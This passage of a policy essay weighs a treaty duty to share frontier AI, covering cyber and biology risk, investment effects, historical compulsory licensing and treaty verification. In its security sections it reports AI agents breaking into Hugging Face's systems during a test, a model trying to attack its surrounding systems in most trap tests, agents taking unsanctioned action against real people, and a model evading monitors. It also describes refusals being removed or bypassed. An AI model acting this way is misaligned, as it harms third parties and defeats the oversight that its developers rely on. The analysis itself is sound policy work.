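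Money also made the ozone duty easier for companies to accept, because the fund could pay for a patent instead of confiscating it. But all the money the fund approved in over thirty years would cover only about a fifth of the $20.6 billion that a leading AI cluster is projected to cost in 2028. A fund of similar size could pay for testers, training and a great deal of hosted access, but not for every member to develop frontier AI.

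## The objection that sharing spreads dangerous capabilities

A treaty could have a generous fund and precise wording and still be a mistake if the technology it spread were dangerous enough. Critics of a duty to share AI argue roughly as follows:

1. Frontier models can help people do serious harm, for example by breaking into computer networks or making biological weapons.
2. Each additional holder of such a model adds some risk that somebody will misuse it, steal it or lose control of it.
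3. Nobody can recall a model's weights after sharing them, so a mistake is permanent.
4. So a duty to share would raise the danger for everyone, including countries that neither gave nor received anything.

Poor countries would face this danger too. Dennis and colleagues point out that such harms cross borders and might be worse in low- and middle-income countries, which have fewer resources to prevent an attack or recover from one. A criminal could steal a model from one recipient under the treaty and use it to steal patient records from a health ministry that had received the same model.

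The objection is stronger against a duty to share than against voluntary sharing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) recounts that the company delayed parts of the development and release of its model GPT-6 Astra after it began to suspect that the model was exceptionally good at hacking. A state with a treaty deadline for delivering its best model could not delay without breaking its word, unless the treaty allowed delays for safety. A reluctant state might then repeatedly claim safety problems to avoid sharing.

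### What frontier models can already do

The best evidence for the first premise concerns hacking, and most of it comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In April 2026, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model was the first to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network from start to finish. AISI estimated that the 32 steps would take a human expert 20 hours. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, and a later version succeeded in six of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. But nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

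AISI has since built a much better protected network, without deliberately leaving a way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

This test also had limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of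 Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A health ministry with only one security engineer, for example, may well be an easier target.

In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, by the end of a two-year treaty negotiation, models could handle tasks about 34 times as long as at the start. Models released in the spring exceeded this trend. AISI does not know whether the faster pace will last, and its estimates for the longest tasks depend on only six examples.

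OpenAI has given Astra its first "Critical" rating for cybersecurity. The company believes that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Outside testers also found a large jump, which matters because a company may want to advertise how powerful its product is. Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

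OpenAI nevertheless released Astra widely on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). It could do this because the model stays on servers it controls. The company planned to limit the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help, up from 59% for its predecessor. Other software monitors for abuse, and riskier accounts face stricter limits.

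If OpenAI had to deliver the weights, the recipient would get the model's trained refusals but none of the protection around the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that such refusals are often easy to remove. The third premise is therefore about more than recalling a file, because the giver also loses the ability to fix weaknesses discovered later or to notice anyone exploiting them.

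The evidence on biology and chemistry is older and less direct. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that models had matched experts on open-ended questions in 2024 and now beat them by up to 60%. According to the British science ministry's release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AI also helps non-experts succeed at laboratory work they once could not have done. Neither finding shows that a model could enable an amateur to make a weapon, which also requires materials, equipment and practice. But even a small chance of an engineered disease matters, because it could kill far more people than a hacked network.

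### How risk grows with the number of holders

The second premise is partly arithmetic. Suppose each holder of a frontier model's weights has a 1% chance every year of a grave accident or theft, independently of the others. Nobody knows the true figure, so this one is only illustrative. With three holders, the chance that all of them get through a year safely is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97%, so the chance of at least one grave accident or theft is about 3%. With thirty holders it is 26%. Over ten years, the chance rises to 26% with three holders and 95% with thirty.

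| Holders and the yearly risk of each | Chance of at least one grave event in a year |
|---|---|
| 3 holders at 1% | 3% |
| 30 holders at 1% | 26% |
| 30 holders at 1%, with half of the risk from a common cause | 14% |
| 30 holders at 0.1% | 3% |
| 3 holders at 1% and 27 at 0.1% | 6% |
| 3 holders at 1% and 27 at 3% | 57% |

The risks are unlikely to be independent, because many holders might use the same software and share its flaws. If a single shared flaw were the only danger, the chance of a grave event would stay at 1% with any number of holders, but the event would hit all of them at once. For theft, this is better than independent risks, because one stolen copy does about as much damage as thirty. For accidents, thirty simultaneous failures may be worse than thirty in different years, because no unaffected country would be left to help.

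Better safety practice could offset the growth in holders, but ten times as many holders would need a tenfold cut in the risk each one poses. Thirty holders with a 0.1% risk each are about as safe as three with a 1% risk each. New holders could also be more careless than existing ones. Dennis and colleagues expect uniform security standards to be harder to maintain in a more diverse group. For similar reasons, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests that a body set up to spread AI may have to exclude states likely to use the technology for non-peaceful purposes, or admit only those that join a system of common rules.

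Hosted access adds users without adding holders, so these figures don't apply to it. It might reduce the number of holders. If ten states would otherwise train their own frontier models, and each carries a 1% yearly risk, the combined risk is nearly 10% a year. If a reliable promise of hosted access persuaded seven of them not to train one, the risk would fall to about 3%. Users can still misuse a hosted model, but the provider has a chance to notice and stop them.

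### When OpenAI lost control of its agents

Even the leading developers do not always keep their systems under control. In July 2026, during an OpenAI hacking test, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week later. The company then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it improved the isolation of its test systems and added monitoring.

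GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved. OpenAI later gave it the hardest tasks from the same test, without the safeguards that protect ordinary users, and set traps to see whether it would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. If a treaty had obliged OpenAI to hand over Sol's weights before July, the recipients would have been running a model with this tendency, and OpenAI could only have warned them.

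Critics can say that if a company with so many specialists needed a week to notice, a new team of twenty engineers would probably do worse. Even the most careful recipients would be at risk. Later in July, agents that AISI itself was testing took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, as AISI's *Incident Report* describes. AISI's security team investigated after it spotted unusual data leaving its systems.

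Supporters of sharing can answer that OpenAI had shared the model's weights with nobody, and this did not prevent the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI could also teach others its remedies, so a duty to share safety know-how might lower the risk from everyone who holds such a model. This second argument supports a duty to teach, but gives no reason to hand over the model.

### What a few months' delay is worth

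The usual reply to the security objection is that withholding a model doesn't keep its capabilities scarce for long. AISI found in mid-2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, did about as well on short tasks as the leading models of February. In a simulated network attack, it got as far as a model from November 2025.

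Safeguards barely hindered the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a task, but AISI overcame this by repeating the request a few times. A long run of the network attack cost an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro and about $85 with the closed models that AISI compared, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

If the same lag holds for Astra, a model with similar hacking skills will become available for anyone to download sometime between January and April 2027. In that case, a treaty that required OpenAI to deliver Astra's weights on the day of release would add months of risk, but one that required delivery a year later would add very little, since criminals would already have something as good.

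The lag may not hold. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. The Decoder reports that a later British and American test found Kimi K3, another Chinese model, ahead of GLM-5.2 but still far behind the leading American models. AISI's estimate also covers only hacking, so it would be rash to rely on it to justify releasing a model after a year's delay if the main worry about that model were biology.

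Even a delay of a few months has some use. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. If every new closed model has the same head start, defenders keep their advantage indefinitely. But the benefit goes mainly to those who can use the closed model during those months. A foreign hospital without access still gets the repairs that others make to widely used software, but nobody checks the systems that only it uses.

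### Defenders in other countries

Security is therefore one reason to give foreigners access. Critics of the American ban of June 2026 made this point when it ended, including Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker. He said that the controls had restricted only "organizations that desperately need to test their systems and code" (Nextgov). His company sells security products, which may bias him, and "only" is too strong because the ban also stopped any attackers who were using the two models. But attackers could use other models, and law-abiding defenders can't get round a ban as easily.

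Suppose the health ministry's own programmers wrote the app that the rural nurses use. Someone in America will probably fix a flaw in Windows whether or not the ministry has access to Astra, but nobody there will test the ministry's app. A successful run cost AISI $168, and at that price the ministry could test its systems every week for less than $9,000 a year. A criminal could attack them for the same price, so the ministry should have the chance to test them first.

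The ministry can do this without the weights, but it needs permission to use a hosted model's advanced features, which ordinary customers don't get. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to obstruct some legitimate defensive work at first. It plans to open these features to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme, and Anthropic has a similar programme, Project Glasswing, for organisations it trusts.

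A leading state could accept a duty to have such programmes judge foreign hospitals and power companies by the same criteria as American ones. This would be a real obligation, because a refused applicant could point to an American hospital that got in. The main difficulty is that many government security agencies attack foreign networks as well as defend their own, and finding flaws helps with both. The provider could admit hospitals but not intelligence services, and monitor what its customers do. Some hospitals would then get access, but only by letting an American company see the weaknesses in their networks.

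### Matching what states share to the risk

Sharing can be partial. *Structured access* (2022) named the idea that developers can let people use an AI system without giving them the means to get round its safety features. It compares this to a keycard that opens only some rooms in a building. A nurse might get general medical advice and a vetted security engineer might get help finding flaws, but neither would get the model's weights.

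*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) applies a similar idea to a group of allied states that build a model together. In one version, users everywhere connect to a central service. In the other, a licensed organisation in each member state receives the model and runs the service there. Inspectors would watch these organisations to prevent copying and stop them from retraining the model for dangerous purposes, much as nuclear inspectors watch power plants.

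A local licensed copy would make it harder for a supplier to cut off the nurses, but it would also add another holder of the model. Inspectors can't detect copying, so they would have to limit the data leaving the building. The nurses' assistant handles 1.6 billion tokens a day. If half of these are answers, at about four bytes a token, the data centre needs to send out only 3.2 gigabytes a day. A thief limited to that amount would need more than 300 days to send out a one-terabyte model, even if the nurses got no answers, and by then the model would be old. Compressing the file would speed up the theft, and the limit wouldn't stop an employee from carrying the model out on a portable drive, so the building would also need guards.

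States can also share compute to different degrees. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could classify customers' work to check that nobody is using shared machines to train a high-risk model. They also discuss building controls into future chips, which still needs a lot of research. The safest options on their list are basic digital infrastructure, which gives hackers hardly any help, and narrow applications for health or farming. They think states could fund these immediately.

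No safeguard on hosted models is complete. According to DSIT, AISI has found a way round the protections of every system it has tested, although the time its experts needed to find a general method rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. OpenAI admits that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers asked it to. Graded sharing therefore reduces the danger, but some would remain even if every recipient got only hosted access.

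Grading also has a political drawback. Dennis and colleagues warn that restrictions meant to prevent misuse can concentrate power in a small group, whether or not anyone intends it. A chip that sends reports to a foreign inspector may be a reasonable safety measure, but it gives the recipient little independence. The dispute over nuclear exports suggests that recipients will resent such limits for decades if suppliers alone write them.

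### The Oxford framework

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Oxford, is the fullest attempt to combine access with safety. It warns that AI may leave out billions of people, especially in "Global Majority" countries (roughly the developing world), and notes that no system exists to spread AI fairly while also managing its risks.

They then define benefit-sharing as the fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains, and of access to them, "under conditions of safety". The GovAI report's definition did not include that phrase. Under the Oxford definition, handing over a model that made the world much more dangerous would not count as benefit-sharing, however many people wanted the model.

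The framework has three pillars: redistribution of economic gains, transfer of technology together with training, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. Redistribution hardly conflicts with non-proliferation, since money is not a dangerous capability, but technology transfer conflicts with it whenever the technology is powerful enough to be dangerous. The framework also sets out what developing countries need before they are ready and lists specific ways to share.

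*Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) describes some of these ways, which came out of a workshop connected with the framework. One is a public AI infrastructure with small, efficient open models, multilingual data, and computing credits. An Indian supercomputing centre could host it and train programmers from partner countries. Another is a review, led by developing countries, of the good and harm AI does once it is in use there. The workshop also proposed patent pools and licences that open up proprietary models but include safeguards.

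Under the proposal, the country with the rural nurses would get a model it could adapt to the national language, machines to adapt it on, and training for its programmers. The open models in the proposal are modest, so publishing their weights would give criminals little that they can't already download. The review could also collect evidence that AISI's tests don't provide, such as how often an assistant gives nurses wrong doses in a language its developers never tested.

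The framework lists good mechanisms but does not yet oblige states to use them. If states turned it into a treaty, "conditions of safety" would be its most important phrase. An independent panel would again have to decide whether those conditions were met, and the treaty would need a rule for the period while the panel deliberates. Given what the models can do, the cautious rule is to withhold the weights but keep the hosted service running.

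A readiness requirement could also undermine a duty to share, because a country might need help to get the trained engineers and secure data centres it must have to qualify for that help. The treaty could avoid this problem by obliging leading states to provide money, training and small models unconditionally from the start. A country would have to pass a security inspection only before it received anything more dangerous.

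*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a more recent proposal, also favours "controlled" flows of compute, algorithms, data and applications to developing countries. Its precedent is the technology-transfer provisions of TRIPS. This precedent is discouraging because Article 66.2 let each rich state decide what to offer. Adding safety controls to such a weak duty would give a leading state another reason to share nothing.

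To meet the security objection, a duty to share would therefore have to specify exactly which harmless items states must deliver, and on what date. For the newest models, states could guarantee hosted access and reserve the advanced hacking features for defenders who pass a check. They could share the weights once freely available models had caught up in every dangerous field, not just hacking. This arrangement would suit a health ministry quite well, but it would disappoint a government that wanted the newest model on its own soil because it did not trust the supplier.

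## Whether companies would still invest

Delaying delivery of a model's weights makes sharing safer and also matters to the company that paid for the training. A developer spends the money long before it earns anything, because it expects to be the only seller of that model for a while. Critics argue that a duty to share would remove this reward, so companies would train fewer or weaker frontier models, and eventually there would be less to share.

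### A model that costs $2 billion

Suppose a company spends $2 billion on a model that earns $200 million a month, after running costs, until a newer model replaces it 18 months later. The model earns $3.6 billion in total, for a profit of $1.6 billion. Now suppose a treaty gives every member state the weights. Other firms run the same model and charge less, so the developer's income falls by 60%, to $80 million a month. If this happens on the day of release, the model earns $1.44 billion and the company loses $560 million, so a company that expected this would not have trained the model.

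Each month of delay adds $120 million to the developer's income, so it breaks even if sharing starts after about 4.7 months.

| When and how the developer shares | Income over 18 months | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Never | $3.60 billion | $1.60 billion profit |
| At once, without payment | $1.44 billion | $0.56 billion loss |
| After 4.7 months | $2.00 billion | None |
| After 12 months | $2.88 billion | $0.88 billion profit |
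| At once, for royalties of $40 million a month | $2.16 billion | $0.16 billion profit |
| At once, but only in poor countries' markets | $3.49 billion | $1.49 billion profit |

Investors want more than to break even, partly because some models fail. If one model in three earned nothing, the other two would each have to bring in $3 billion to pay for all three. The developer would then need 13 months before it had to share.

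The last row assumes that poor countries provide 5% of the developer's income and that it loses 60% of that. The loss is small only if the copies serve only customers in those countries. If a bank in Frankfurt could rent the model cheaply from a data centre in Nairobi, the developer could lose its rich customers too. Hosted access avoids this problem. The nurses' assistant would cost about $2.9 million a year for one country, so giving the same service to a hundred countries would cost $290 million a year at list price, or 12% of the example model's annual income. The developer's real loss would be lower, since many of these customers would never have paid.

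The 40% figure is invented, and the real one would depend on how many firms could run the model well. Even without a treaty, competition would reduce the developer's income, because open models tend to catch up within three months to a year. If competition alone would have cut income to $80 million a month after a year, sharing the model from then on would cost the developer nothing.

Real developers have had less financial room than the one in the example. In 2024 OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion on revenue of about $3.7 billion. Its revenue has since grown many times over, but costs at the frontier are also rising quickly. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, about 35 times the estimated compute bill for Gemini Ultra in 2023. Investors who cover such costs are hoping for profits years from now, so a treaty could deter them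 long before it forced anyone to hand over a model.

Some AI spending is more exposed to a sharing obligation than the rest. Much of what American companies spend on AI infrastructure goes into data centres that can run any company's model. Their owners might even gain if more firms had good model weights and needed machines to run them.

### What the United States would owe the company

If Congress passed a law compelling a company to hand over weights it had refused to sell, that law would be subject to the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation.

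The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984) extended this protection to trade secrets that state law treats as property. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on safety data for its pesticides, and federal law let the Environmental Protection Agency use such data when it considered rivals' applications. The Court held that this served a public purpose even if competitors benefited most directly, and that Monsanto could claim money for any taking but could not stop the agency from using the data. If courts treated secret model weights the same way, the government could probably share them first and settle compensation afterwards.

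Courts usually award the market value of what the owner lost. In the example, immediate sharing costs the developer $2.16 billion in income. If a court awarded that much, the developer would have no reason to invest less, but taxpayers would pay more for a copy than the developer spent building the original.

The government may owe no compensation if the company knew the rule beforehand. Between 1972 and 1978 the pesticide law promised to keep trade secrets confidential, and the Court thought that breaking this promise could be a taking. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after the law changed in 1978, because it had accepted the new terms in return for permission to sell its pesticides. Congress could try to impose similar terms on future AI models. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a comparable benefit,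 and said Monsanto's case was different because it involved hazardous substances. Frontier AI may be more like pesticides than raisins, but the law would probably be safer if it tied the duty to share to an extra benefit, such as a research subsidy.

Advance notice doesn't solve the investment problem, though. Companies invest because they expect to keep their models to themselves, and advance notice saves the government money by removing that expectation.

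The 1978 pesticide law gave a company ten years of exclusive use of its data on a new active ingredient. Rivals could use most other data, but during the first 15 years after its submission they had to offer to pay for it, and arbitrators set the amount if the companies couldn't agree. An AI treaty could copy this compromise, though its time limits would have to be set in months. The law is a less encouraging precedent for sharing across borders, since it barred the agency from disclosing the data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the owner's consent.

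### German patents after the First World War

Governments have forced companies to share inventions before, and economists have measured the effects. In November 1918, Congress authorised the confiscation of all enemy-owned patents in the United States. From 1919, an American foundation licensed many of them to American firms at below-market rates.

*Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) studied nearly 130,000 American chemical patents from 1875 to 1939, sorted into 7,248 narrow technical categories. In 336 of these, American firms had licensed at least one confiscated patent. The study found that patenting by Americans rose by about 20% in those categories relative to the others. The effect was largest six to nine years after the government had issued most of the licences.

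American firms took nearly a decade to replicate BASF's Haber-Bosch process for making ammonia because BASF had left critical details out of its patents. At a trial in 1923, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia could not make a gout drug from a confiscated German patent.

The American result covers only the recipients of the technology. To test the objection about its owners, Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2015), in *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*, studied German inventors' patenting at home. They sorted 79,591 German chemical patents from 1900 to 1930 into 212 fields. American firms had licensed at least one German invention in 101 of these fields. After 1918, German inventors applied for about three more patents a year in each of those 101 fields than the trend in the other fields would suggest, a 28% increase on the earlier average of about 11. The published version,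 *Compulsory licensing and innovation* (2017), reports a 30% increase in patenting among the firms whose inventions the Americans had licensed.

A firm can file more patents without doing more research, for example to create legal obstacles around an old invention. Baten and colleagues therefore counted only patents whose owners paid the high renewal fees for at least five years, and found that these rose by 17%. Competition is the most likely explanation for the rise. Nearly 40% of the later patents in the affected fields came from German firms that had not patented in those fields before, and the effect was strongest where a few firms had previously dominated.

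Frontier AI also has a few dominant firms, which might respond the same way, but the German companies lost much less than the developer in the example. The United States took only their American patents, and their new competitors needed years to learn the work. Du Pont's first batches of indigo blue, for instance, came out green. A company with that much time before competitors catch up has good reason to invest in staying ahead.

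### Bell's free patents

In a later, peacetime case, the Bell System, which dominated American telephone service, settled a government lawsuit in 1956 by agreeing to license all its existing patents without charge. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, count 7,820 of them, or 1.3% of all American patents then in force. Most came from Bell Labs, which had invented the transistor.

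Watzinger and colleagues measured how often other companies' new patents cited Bell's. They compared 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 others of the same age and technical class that had previously received as many citations. In the five years after the settlement, the Bell patents received 17% more citations than expected from this comparison. Small and young companies accounted for more than two thirds of the increase.

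None of it happened in telephone equipment, the market the lawsuit was about. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) reached the same conclusion in the published study. Bell still owned the telephone companies that bought the equipment, so a rival could use Bell's inventions but had hardly anyone to sell to. Organisations that adapt shared AI models could face a similar problem. A university in Ghana might adapt a model well and still find few customers if the original developer's assistant comes built into every phone.

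Bell built somewhat less on its own patents after 1956, but the gains elsewhere were larger. Bell's case is weak evidence that an AI developer would also keep investing. Bell was a regulated monopoly whose permitted profit depended on a rate of return, and the settlement barred it from the new industries that its patents helped to create, so it lost no sales there. Watzinger and colleagues conclude that Bell probably had no disincentive to invest.

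The settlement's terms are more useful as a precedent. Bell let others use its existing patents for free but could charge reasonable royalties on later ones. A treaty could likewise require developers to publish superseded models for free but let them charge for newer ones.

### China's price of entry

The German and American cases were single events, whereas a treaty would apply to every new AI model. The closest evidence on a standing rule comes from China, where foreign companies have long had to share technology with local partners. *Quid Pro Quo* (Holmes, McGrattan and Prescott, 2015) uses a model of the world economy to estimate how this affected investment. In the model, companies invest in designs that they can use in many countries at once, such as that of a new car. China's terms were secret, so the economists inferred them from the flow of foreign investment into the country.

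*The Costs of Quid Pro Quo* (Prescott, 2015) estimates that China's policy had left advanced countries' stock of such knowledge about 5% smaller by 2010 than it would otherwise have been, and that more than half of the technology Chinese firms owned had come from foreign companies. Holmes and colleagues also found large gains for China and losses for the countries that invested there. These results come from a simulation, and nobody can check them against a world without the policy. But they suggest that a standing rule would reduce investment noticeably, though it would fall well short of making investment collapse.

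The cost depended partly on the size of the market. China's is huge. General Motors sold more than 30% of its vehicles there, so it had to take Chinese terms into account when it designed a car. The same demand from a small country would hardly affect a multinational's plans, because so little of the company's profit comes from there. This supports the last row of the table, in which sharing with poor countries cost the developer little.

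The other condition is that the local partner could use the technology only in China. When a Chinese firm and a foreign one jointly owned a Chinese patent, the Chinese firm's name almost never appeared on the matching patent abroad. Prescott points out that General Motors would have had little reason to share its designs if its partner could then sell the same cars in the United States. In the model, no technology leaks across the border, though Prescott expects some to leak in practice. An AI model's weights would be much harder to contain than car designs, since anyone who ran them could sell access to the AI over the internet.

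### From published patents to secret weights

The three cases are therefore better evidence about old patents and separate markets than about frontier weights. A forced patent licence gives others permission to use something they can already read about. The practical knowledge stays with the inventor, which is why American chemists struggled for years. Weights contain the result of that knowledge in a form others can use immediately. A competitor with enough chips could offer the model to customers within days, so the owner would lose its advantage much sooner than the German firms did. The historical studies therefore probably understate the harm from forced sharing of weights.

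A developer that shares its weights keeps one advantage, because recipients can't learn from them how to train the next model, just as the health ministry could not learn from the nurses' assistant how to build another one. A duty to share know-how would instead do little damage to sales in the first months, because recipients need time to learn, but it would help competitors with every later generation. A developer might therefore prefer to send engineers abroad if it is concerned about the short run, but might prefer to give up last year's weights if it is concerned about the long run.

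One-off compulsion is also a poor guide to the effects of a permanent rule. Once a company has paid for an invention, a government gains by making it share, because the invention exists either way. But if companies expect to be forced to share again, they invest less. Baten and colleagues conclude that compulsory licensing can promote innovation only if governments can credibly limit it to emergencies. Moser and Voena also think the harm may be small when compulsion is a single response to an emergency.

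Companies can plan for a permanent rule, an advantage that these warnings leave out. A new medicine's patent, for example, lasts 20 years from the application, after which anyone may use the invention. Drug companies still invest because they have a long time to sell the medicine first. A treaty that let developers keep each model to themselves for a year, and paid them for earlier access, might worry investors less than a government that could seize a model whenever it chose. But companies would have to believe that the period would stay at a year. In the example, shortening it from 12 months to four would turn a profit of $880 million into a loss of $80 million, and recipient states would press for a similar cut at every review.

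### Could slower investment be a good thing?

Some supporters of sharing would accept the critics' prediction and welcome the result, because work on preventing harm would have more time to keep up. Amodei wants a slowdown for the same reason. A smaller reward for coming first would also weaken one of the motives for racing.

However, a company with less money might cut back on safety tests, which bring in little revenue, and a developer that will soon lose its exclusivity has a reason to start selling quickly. The strength of that incentive depends partly on when the treaty starts counting the delay before sharing. Suppose the delay is six months, the model becomes obsolete 18 months after training ends, and the developer spends the first three months on tests. If the delay runs from the end of training, the tests cost the developer three months of exclusive sales, or $600 million. If it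 runs from release, the developer still gets six months of exclusive sales and loses only three months of shared income at the end, or $240 million. The same tests would cost $600 million without any treaty, so counting from release would make testing cheaper than it is now. But it would also let a company keep its best model for its own use without having to share it.

A duty to share would also slow investment in beneficial projects, because it reduces the reward for a model that finds new medicines as much as for one that breaks into computer networks. If only American companies had to share, the slowdown would help their Chinese competitors catch up, which may or may not make the race between them safer.

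The reply that a slowdown would be welcome also conflicts with other parts of the case for sharing. A government that fully compensated its companies would remove their reason to slow down, so supporters can't count on both compensation and a slowdown. A country that hopes to depend less on foreign suppliers also needs a steady supply of good models. If states want to slow the frontier, an agreed limit on training compute would be more direct, and it would preserve companies' incentive to make existing models cheaper and safer.

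## Whether states would join and comply

Even if companies could accept the terms, governments would have to accept them too. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so a duty to share AI would achieve little if the United States and China both stayed out. The US Constitution also requires two thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, and the Senate has never approved the Law of the Sea Convention, even after its terms were softened in 1994.

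### What the two leading states would gain

The American government already lets other countries have AI, but it chooses who gets it and on what terms. It also works hard to keep advanced chips from China. According to Mondaq, official guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that a company headquartered in China needs an American licence for such chips even if it is located in another country.

The main reason to doubt that the United States would accept a general duty to share is that it can bargain with one country at a time. It can ask each government to enforce its chip controls and adopt its safety rules, on terms that it sets separately and can revise later. A general duty might secure these commitments too, but it would give the same terms to countries with nothing to offer. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) gives the best American reason to accept one anyway, which is that a credible plan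 for shared prosperity could draw countries away from China's development programmes.

China would probably have less to lose, at least if the duty covered only weights, because its companies already publish the weights of strong models. If the duty covered compute and didn't exclude rivals, China might get American chips. However, it would have to admit inspectors and could no longer choose whom to help.

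Each government would therefore find it easiest to accept a duty to supply what it already supplies. Such a duty would probably change as little as Article 66.2 of TRIPS did.

Each might also wait for the other to ratify first. Drafters can deal with this by making the treaty take effect only when both have ratified it, but then either can block it. The nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states and has never taken effect, partly because the United States and China signed but have not ratified it.

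States could also join and later withdraw. The NPT lets a member withdraw on three months' notice, about as long as open models took to catch up with closed ones, according to Epoch AI's 2025 estimate. Under a similar clause, a state that had just trained an extraordinary model could leave before its first delivery was due. A two-year notice period would protect recipients better but would deter some states from joining.

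### Keeping the best model at home

A state could also stay in the treaty and deliver everything on the list while holding back the most important technology. In October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of mathematics papers written by a model it had not released. This was not improper, since developers test models before they sell them, but a duty that begins at release would not cover such a model. If a company used a model internally for six months and the treaty then allowed a year's delay, recipients would get it 18 months after the company began using it.

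The drafters could start the clock at the end of training, or cover every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Either way, somebody would have to know that the model existed. That may be feasible when the developer is a company with thousands of employees, but O'Keefe expects states to be worse at regulating their own projects than private ones. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think that large secret government facilities for AI probably don't exist yet, but that governments may build them as they recognize the stakes.

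The giver might also hand over a weakened copy. If the developer sells the same model as a service, the recipient can test for this by sending a thousand difficult questions to both versions, with random variation turned off, and comparing the answers. Differences in hardware would cause a few mismatches, but a weakened copy would do consistently worse. This test does not work for an unreleased model, because the recipient has nothing to compare the copy with.

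### What an inspector could check

Chips are physical, so compute is the easiest thing to check. Haydn Belfield proposes a chip registry in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Each advanced chip would have a unique identity number, and companies would report every sale or transfer. He thinks a basic version would need reports from only six companies, including Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, and TSMC, which manufactures them.

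Inspectors would not have to look at every chip. Suppose a country has registered 100,000 and secretly passed 1,000 of them to someone else. An inspector who asks to see 300 randomly chosen chips has a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing.

An inspector's computer can also help to prove where a chip is by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Belfield writes that a chip diverted from Europe to China would answer a few microseconds late, but the delay over 8,000 kilometres would be about 80 milliseconds, which is much easier to detect.

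Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. A treaty might allow a data centre to run a model for nurses but not to train a frontier model, and the same machines can do both. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuous physical access until engineers have built tamper-resistant monitoring into the chips. They would also ban groups of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to many universities.

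Small errors in this accounting could hide a large training run. Suppose inspectors can explain what 80% of the chips in a cluster of 100,000 H100s did last year. The other 20,000, working at 40% of their top speed, could have done about 2.5 × 10²⁶ calculations, roughly 12 times as many as it took to train GPT-4.

An inspector can check that a file of model weights is genuine. When training ends, the developer gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single number in it. The recipient computes the code for the file it receives, and the two codes should match. But the fingerprint doesn't show whether the developer has a better model or the recipient has made extra copies.

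Know-how is the hardest to check. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers to enforce a ban on some AI research, and inspectors can use the same methods here. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the research they want banned, so interviewing them is at least conceivable. But to tell whether a company has taught others everything it owes, an inspector must already know what the company knows.

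A recipient can partly test whether the developer has shared all its methods. The recipient's engineers train a small model with the methods they have learned and compare it with one that the developer trained using the same compute and data. If theirs is much worse, the developer may have left something out, or the engineers may have made a mistake. The test would also miss methods that matter only in very large training runs.

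Any of these checks could expose trade secrets. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for that reason. Belfield proposes letting inspectors look only at a few randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring. This could work for compute, but not for a duty to share know-how, because the company would have to hand over the trade secret itself.

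### What recipients might do

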